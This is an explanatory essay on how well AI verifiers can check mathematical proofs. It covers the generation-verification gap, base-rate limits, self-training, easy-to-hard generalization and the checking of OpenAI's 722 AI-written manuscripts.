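The theory assumes an oracle, such as a human expert, that is always right. In the example with ten steps and 24 attempts at each, the expert might have to label 240 steps for a single training problem. At the 16 minutes per step that the annotators of Hard2Verify needed, this would take 64 hours.

Balcan and colleagues describe one way to avoid needing an expert to answer queries during training. If each problem has only a small number of correct solutions and someone has listed them all in advance, a partial solution is correct exactly when it matches the beginning of one on the list, so a program can answer every query. This could work for puzzles or plans with a limited set of moves. It wouldn't work for ordinary mathematical prose, where even a quadratic equation can be solved by several methods, each of which can be written in countless ways.

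The theory therefore explains how to use correct labels well, but people or some other reliable source still have to provide them. A proof assistant could provide them for formal steps. Labels from a model's own votes or from repeated readings are sometimes wrong, and a wrong correction could lead the learner to permanently rule out the perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open question, so their guarantees don't yet cover a verifier that labels its own training data.

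## Can a verifier stay reliable on problems harder than those it learned from?

On problems that no expert can solve, nobody can act as the oracle that Balcan and colleagues assume, so the verifier has to rely on what it learned from easier problems. People hope this will work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. But how much easier checking is depends on the task and the model. Even a verifier that stays equally accurate becomes less useful as correct solutions become rarer.

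### How much better is a model at judging than at solving?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage by using a verifier as a filter. Let f be a generator and J(f) its accuracy, the share of its solutions that reach the right answer. A verifier g scores several solutions to each problem, and the filter drops those below a threshold. If f_g stands for the generator's output after filtering, the generation-verification gap is

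gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

If a generator gets a problem right 40% of the time, and 55% of the solutions that pass the filter are right, the gap is 15 points. When the same model generates and verifies the solutions, the gap is roughly what the model can gain by training on its own filtered solutions. The relative gap is the improvement on each problem divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is 15/60, or 0.25.

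Song and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024, using 128 solutions per problem. On grade-school and MATH problems, the smallest models solved some problems but had almost no gap with any of the prompting methods. When the models explained each judgment and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The researchers also paired different generators and verifiers. A larger verifier widened the gap for a given generator. A stronger generator narrowed it for a given verifier, because its errors were harder to detect.

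"Right" here means a right final answer, so these gaps don't show whether a model can find a wrong step.

### The same accuracy is worth less on harder problems

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones, however hard the problem is. If a share π of the generator's solutions is sound, then the share of accepted solutions that are sound is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)).

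| Sound before checking | Sound among those accepted | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points | 0.44 |
| 1% | 8% | 7 points | 0.07 |

In the last row, 10 of the 1,000 solutions are sound. The verifier accepts 9 of these and 99 of the 990 flawed ones. For 90% of the accepted solutions to be sound, it could accept only about 1 in 1,000 flawed solutions, instead of 1 in 10.

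The gap is 40 points in both of the first two rows, but a developer who trained on the accepted solutions would have 10% bad data in one case and 50% in the other. So a large gap doesn't guarantee clean training data.

Real verifiers also usually become less accurate as problems get harder. All four PRMs in the Qwen team's comparison of label sources scored lower on the hardest part of ProcessBench than on the grade-school part.

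More checks would help if they were independent. If a verifier accepts 90% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by 9. Three independent acceptances multiply them by 729, which raises a 1% chance to 88%. But related models share many errors. In Moshkov and colleagues' test, a panel that required 16 unanimous judgments accepted 18.7% of correct proofs and 1.1% of incorrect ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds by only about 17. At those rates, if 1% of proofs were correct, only about 15% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

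### Can a closed loop add anything?

Suppose a model writes solutions, judges them and trains on its own verdicts, with no outside check. There is a simple argument from information theory that it can't learn anything new about correctness this way. Let T be the truth about which solutions are correct, M the model at the start, and D the data it produces. D depends on T only through M, so

I(T; D) ≤ I(T; M),

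where I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. Training on D can't give the model information about T that M didn't already contain.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but point out that a model may contain knowledge it can't easily use. They call the process of making such knowledge usable sharpening. Let r_self(y | x) be a score that the original model gives to a solution y of problem x. A sharpened model returns, at least approximately, the solution with the highest score:

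π̂(x) ≈ the y that maximizes r_self(y | x).

The simplest score is the log probability the original model assigns to the whole solution. A model can easily compute this for a given solution, but finding the highest-scoring solution is much harder, and no efficient method is known for the worst case.

For example, suppose a model begins with approach A 60% of the time and approach B 40% of the time. A leads to three different solutions with equal probability, so each has an overall probability of 0.2. B leads to one particular solution 90% of the time, so that solution has an overall probability of 0.36. If the model takes the most likely opening, it chooses A and misses the most likely solution. Sampling many solutions and scoring them would find B's solution, and training on it would teach the model to produce it directly, changing the model's answer without any outside information.

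This calculation doesn't make B's solution correct. Sharpening improves accuracy only if the solutions a model is most certain of tend to be right, and Huang and colleagues say this isn't clear in advance. In their tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often did better than taking the most likely next word at each step. Their theory also shows that simple filtering works only if the original model already gives good solutions enough probability. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can get around this limit, but it still searches for solutions with a high self-score, so it can't correct a score that favours a wrong solution.

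The argument from information theory is weaker than it looks for mathematics. Whether a proof is valid follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, whereas a fact such as someone's date of birth can't be worked out by reasoning. A model that has learned the definitions and rules therefore has all the information it needs to check a proof, though it may be unable to work out the consequences.

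Song and colleagues' results fit this distinction. On 3,610 factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter (72B) Qwen2 model answered 41.5% correctly, but filtering changed the accuracy of every Qwen2 model by less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72B model raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its own answers. The 7B and smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku, even though the prompt explained how to check a solution. Similarly, a verifier that knows the rules of logic may be unable to apply them to a long proof.

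### How long do the gains last?

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5 models of 7B to 72B parameters for several rounds on the models' own filtered solutions. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Some of the early improvement came from the 7B and 14B models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

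The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely than before to give a right answer at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognize correct answers they rarely gave, and that self-training therefore made those answers even rarer. This would do the most damage on hard problems, where nearly all correct answers are rare.

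*MM-Zero* (2026) reports longer-lasting gains from a system that trains on visual problems without external data. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and to 56.6% after two more, with no sign of levelling off. This suggests that gains don't always stop after two or three rounds. But five rounds is a short run, and the figures measure how well the model solves problems, not how accurate its training signal remained.

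A model that can't filter its own solutions will also struggle to correct them unaided, because it can't reliably tell which ones are wrong. Newer models can correct their own solutions, but the clearest successes came after training with outside information. On the hardest science questions, Wu and Raghunathan's model gained almost nothing from revising with an untrained copy of itself, but a great deal once that copy had been trained with reference solutions. DeepSeekMath-V2 can find faults in its own proofs, but its training started from expert grades.

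### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer may have correct labels for easy problems but only the questions for hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a verifier trained on the easy problems would still work on the hard ones. They used MATH, whose problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. They trained generators and verifiers on levels 1 to 3, some with PRM800K's human step labels and others with Math-Shepherd's automatic ones, and tested them on all five levels.

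Weighting each solution's vote by the verifier's score gave better results than plain majority voting, and the advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that verifiers generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than generators do. The advantage may be larger on hard problems partly because majority voting is already right on most easy ones, which leaves a verifier little to improve.

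The verifier was also used to train the generator, so training could include hard problems without their answers. The table shows accuracy for a 7B generator and a verifier trained on PRM800K.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Final answers as reward, easy problems only | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Verifier added, all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |

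The improvement on hard problems is small. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the generator went from 32 correct answers to 39. Adding the verifier and the hard problems accounts for only two of the seven extra correct answers. Sun and colleagues emphasize another generator, trained with Math-Shepherd's labels on the easy levels, which reached 34.0% overall and beat an earlier model trained on all levels. Reinforcement learning gave that generator 26 more correct answers, but 23 were on easy problems. With a different training algorithm, including the hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%.

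The pattern was similar in programming. A 34B verifier trained only on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each harder problem. Its choice passed every test on 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the generator's single most likely program. At competition level, the number of solved problems rose from one to three out of 100.

A verifier can still help choose solutions to problems somewhat harder than those it was trained on. But all the MATH problems come from the same kind of school competition, and the gap between level 3 and level 5 is much smaller than the gap between competition problems and research. Later verifiers have been tested further from their training data, and LeanPRM's verifier improved on olympiad-level proofs, but humans could still grade those proofs.

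Sun and colleagues contrast their approach with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model labels hard problems for a stronger model to learn from. Some of the labels are wrong, but if the mistakes are random, the stronger model can plausibly still learn what the correct labels have in common. If the weaker model consistently accepts flawed arguments that look standard, the stronger model can learn to accept them too.

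Evidence is mixed on whether a weak verifier can help with a strong generator's reasoning. Sun and colleagues' 7B verifier helped select better solutions from a 34B generator, while Song and colleagues found that a smaller verifier doesn't always produce a positive gap for a larger generator. Sun and colleagues trained their verifiers on labelled solutions, whereas Song and colleagues only prompted theirs, which may explain the difference. Neither experiment trained a stronger verifier on a weaker one's labels, which would test weak-to-strong generalization more directly.

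### Problems that come with their own check

A model can also write its own training problems and make them harder as it improves, but it then needs their answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) distinguishes such systems by where the answers come from. In R-Zero, the model generates both the questions and the answers. The paper's own system, R-Few, uses the same loop but gives the question writer some human examples to imitate and adds human problems to the training set.

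R-Few selects problems of medium difficulty, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. The model's answers to medium problems vary more than its answers to easy ones, so the answer it chooses is less likely to be right. If the most common answer appears in half of the attempts, it may be correct, but the correct answer could easily be among the other half. In a system like R-Zero, the labels should therefore become less accurate as the problems get harder, unless the solver improves just as fast.

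*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this by using programming tasks. One model proposes and solves three kinds of task: predicting what a program will output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits given examples. The system runs the program in Python to get the correct output. For instance, the model might write a program that repeatedly transforms a list of numbers, and then have to predict the final list. Adding more transformations makes the prediction harder, but Python's result stays just as reliable, unlike the judgments of a learned verifier.

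This works only for tasks whose answers a program can determine. Running the code also checks only the answer, so it can miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct prediction.

For factual questions, the information has to come from outside the model. SPICE, another system that R-Few's developers used for comparison, bases its questions and answers on a large collection of documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question writer and a solver that use a search engine, with no human-written training questions or answers. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out new knowledge here, because searching brings in new information. But the search engine only returns documents, so the model still has to judge answers from them and can misread them.

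Yang and colleagues argue that, in general, feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. They also warn that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines.

### What checking has shown about 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

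OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

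Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI found it, the company's own checks can catch such errors, though in this case they did so only after publication.

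Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has carefully checked all the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked.

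The base-rate calculation gives a rough idea of how strict the selection had to be. Suppose each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, and 90% of the families are right. Then about 37 flawed results passed the checks, and the model failed on more than 3,600 problems. If it produced a flawed result for each of those problems, the checks accepted about 1% of the flawed results. Checks that accepted 10% would have let through more than 360, nearly as many as there are families in the release. But if the model reported no solution for most of the problems it couldn't solve, much weaker checks could have produced the same collection. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help settle this.

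Human checking is slow and selective. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Manuscripts that experts find uninteresting may never get a careful reading.

Models can read all the results, but nobody yet knows how far to trust their verdicts. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results. In an article republished as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, she writes that it called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. That could be an impressive catch or a false alarm, and someone has to establish whether the proof is right to find out. Even then, one verdict is little evidence of how reliable the model is.

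### Scoring verdicts that nobody could grade at the time

A developer can record a verifier's verdicts on new proofs and compare them with formal proofs that arrive later. This comparison works only if the formal proof follows the same argument as the proof the verifier checked. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

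Such a formalization can confirm the theorem without confirming any step of the paper's proof. If a verifier had accepted the paper, a developer comparing that verdict with the Lean result would count it as right, even if the written proof had a gap.

The formal statement can also differ from the claim that people care about. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A panel of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog at Columbia University, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The same blog's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* says that in assessing this result, the panel mainly checked that the Lean statements agree with the prose claims. The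 blog is strongly critical of OpenAI, but the dispute shows why someone has to compare the theorem with the announced claim, since Lean can't check whether they match.

Planted errors can be used to test a verifier on hard problems. A tester takes a hard proof that Lean has accepted, makes one step provably false, and translates the result into prose. The verifier should reject it. But models often recognize planted errors much more easily than natural ones, so a high score would probably overstate how well the verifier catches natural errors. A low score would be more informative, because a verifier that misses planted errors is unlikely to do better on natural ones.

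OpenAI's corrections could provide a small test with natural errors. The company keeps earlier versions public, and each withdrawn manuscript now has a note explaining the gap. A tester could remove the notes and see whether a verifier finds the same faults, then check whether it accepts the corrected versions of the revised papers. However, only 17 manuscripts have been withdrawn or revised, not all of the revisions concern faulty proofs, and later models may have been trained on the corrections.

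Experts can also confirm or reject results over time. To estimate the error rate fairly, they would have to check a random sample of the accepted proofs, including uninteresting ones. If they checked 60 and found no errors, up to about 5% of accepted proofs could still be flawed.

Recently solved problems offer a quicker test. In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, experts set ten research-level problems, at least two of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review.

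None of these tests can easily show that a verifier is accurate enough for very hard problems. When only 1% of solutions are sound, a verifier that accepts 90% of the sound ones can accept at most about 1 in 1,000 flawed solutions if 90% of everything it accepts is to be sound. Showing this with 95% confidence would require it to reject about 3,000 flawed solutions without a mistake. Experts can't supply that many natural errors at research level. Planting errors with a program would produce enough, but a verifier that caught them all might still miss the errors that generators make on their own.
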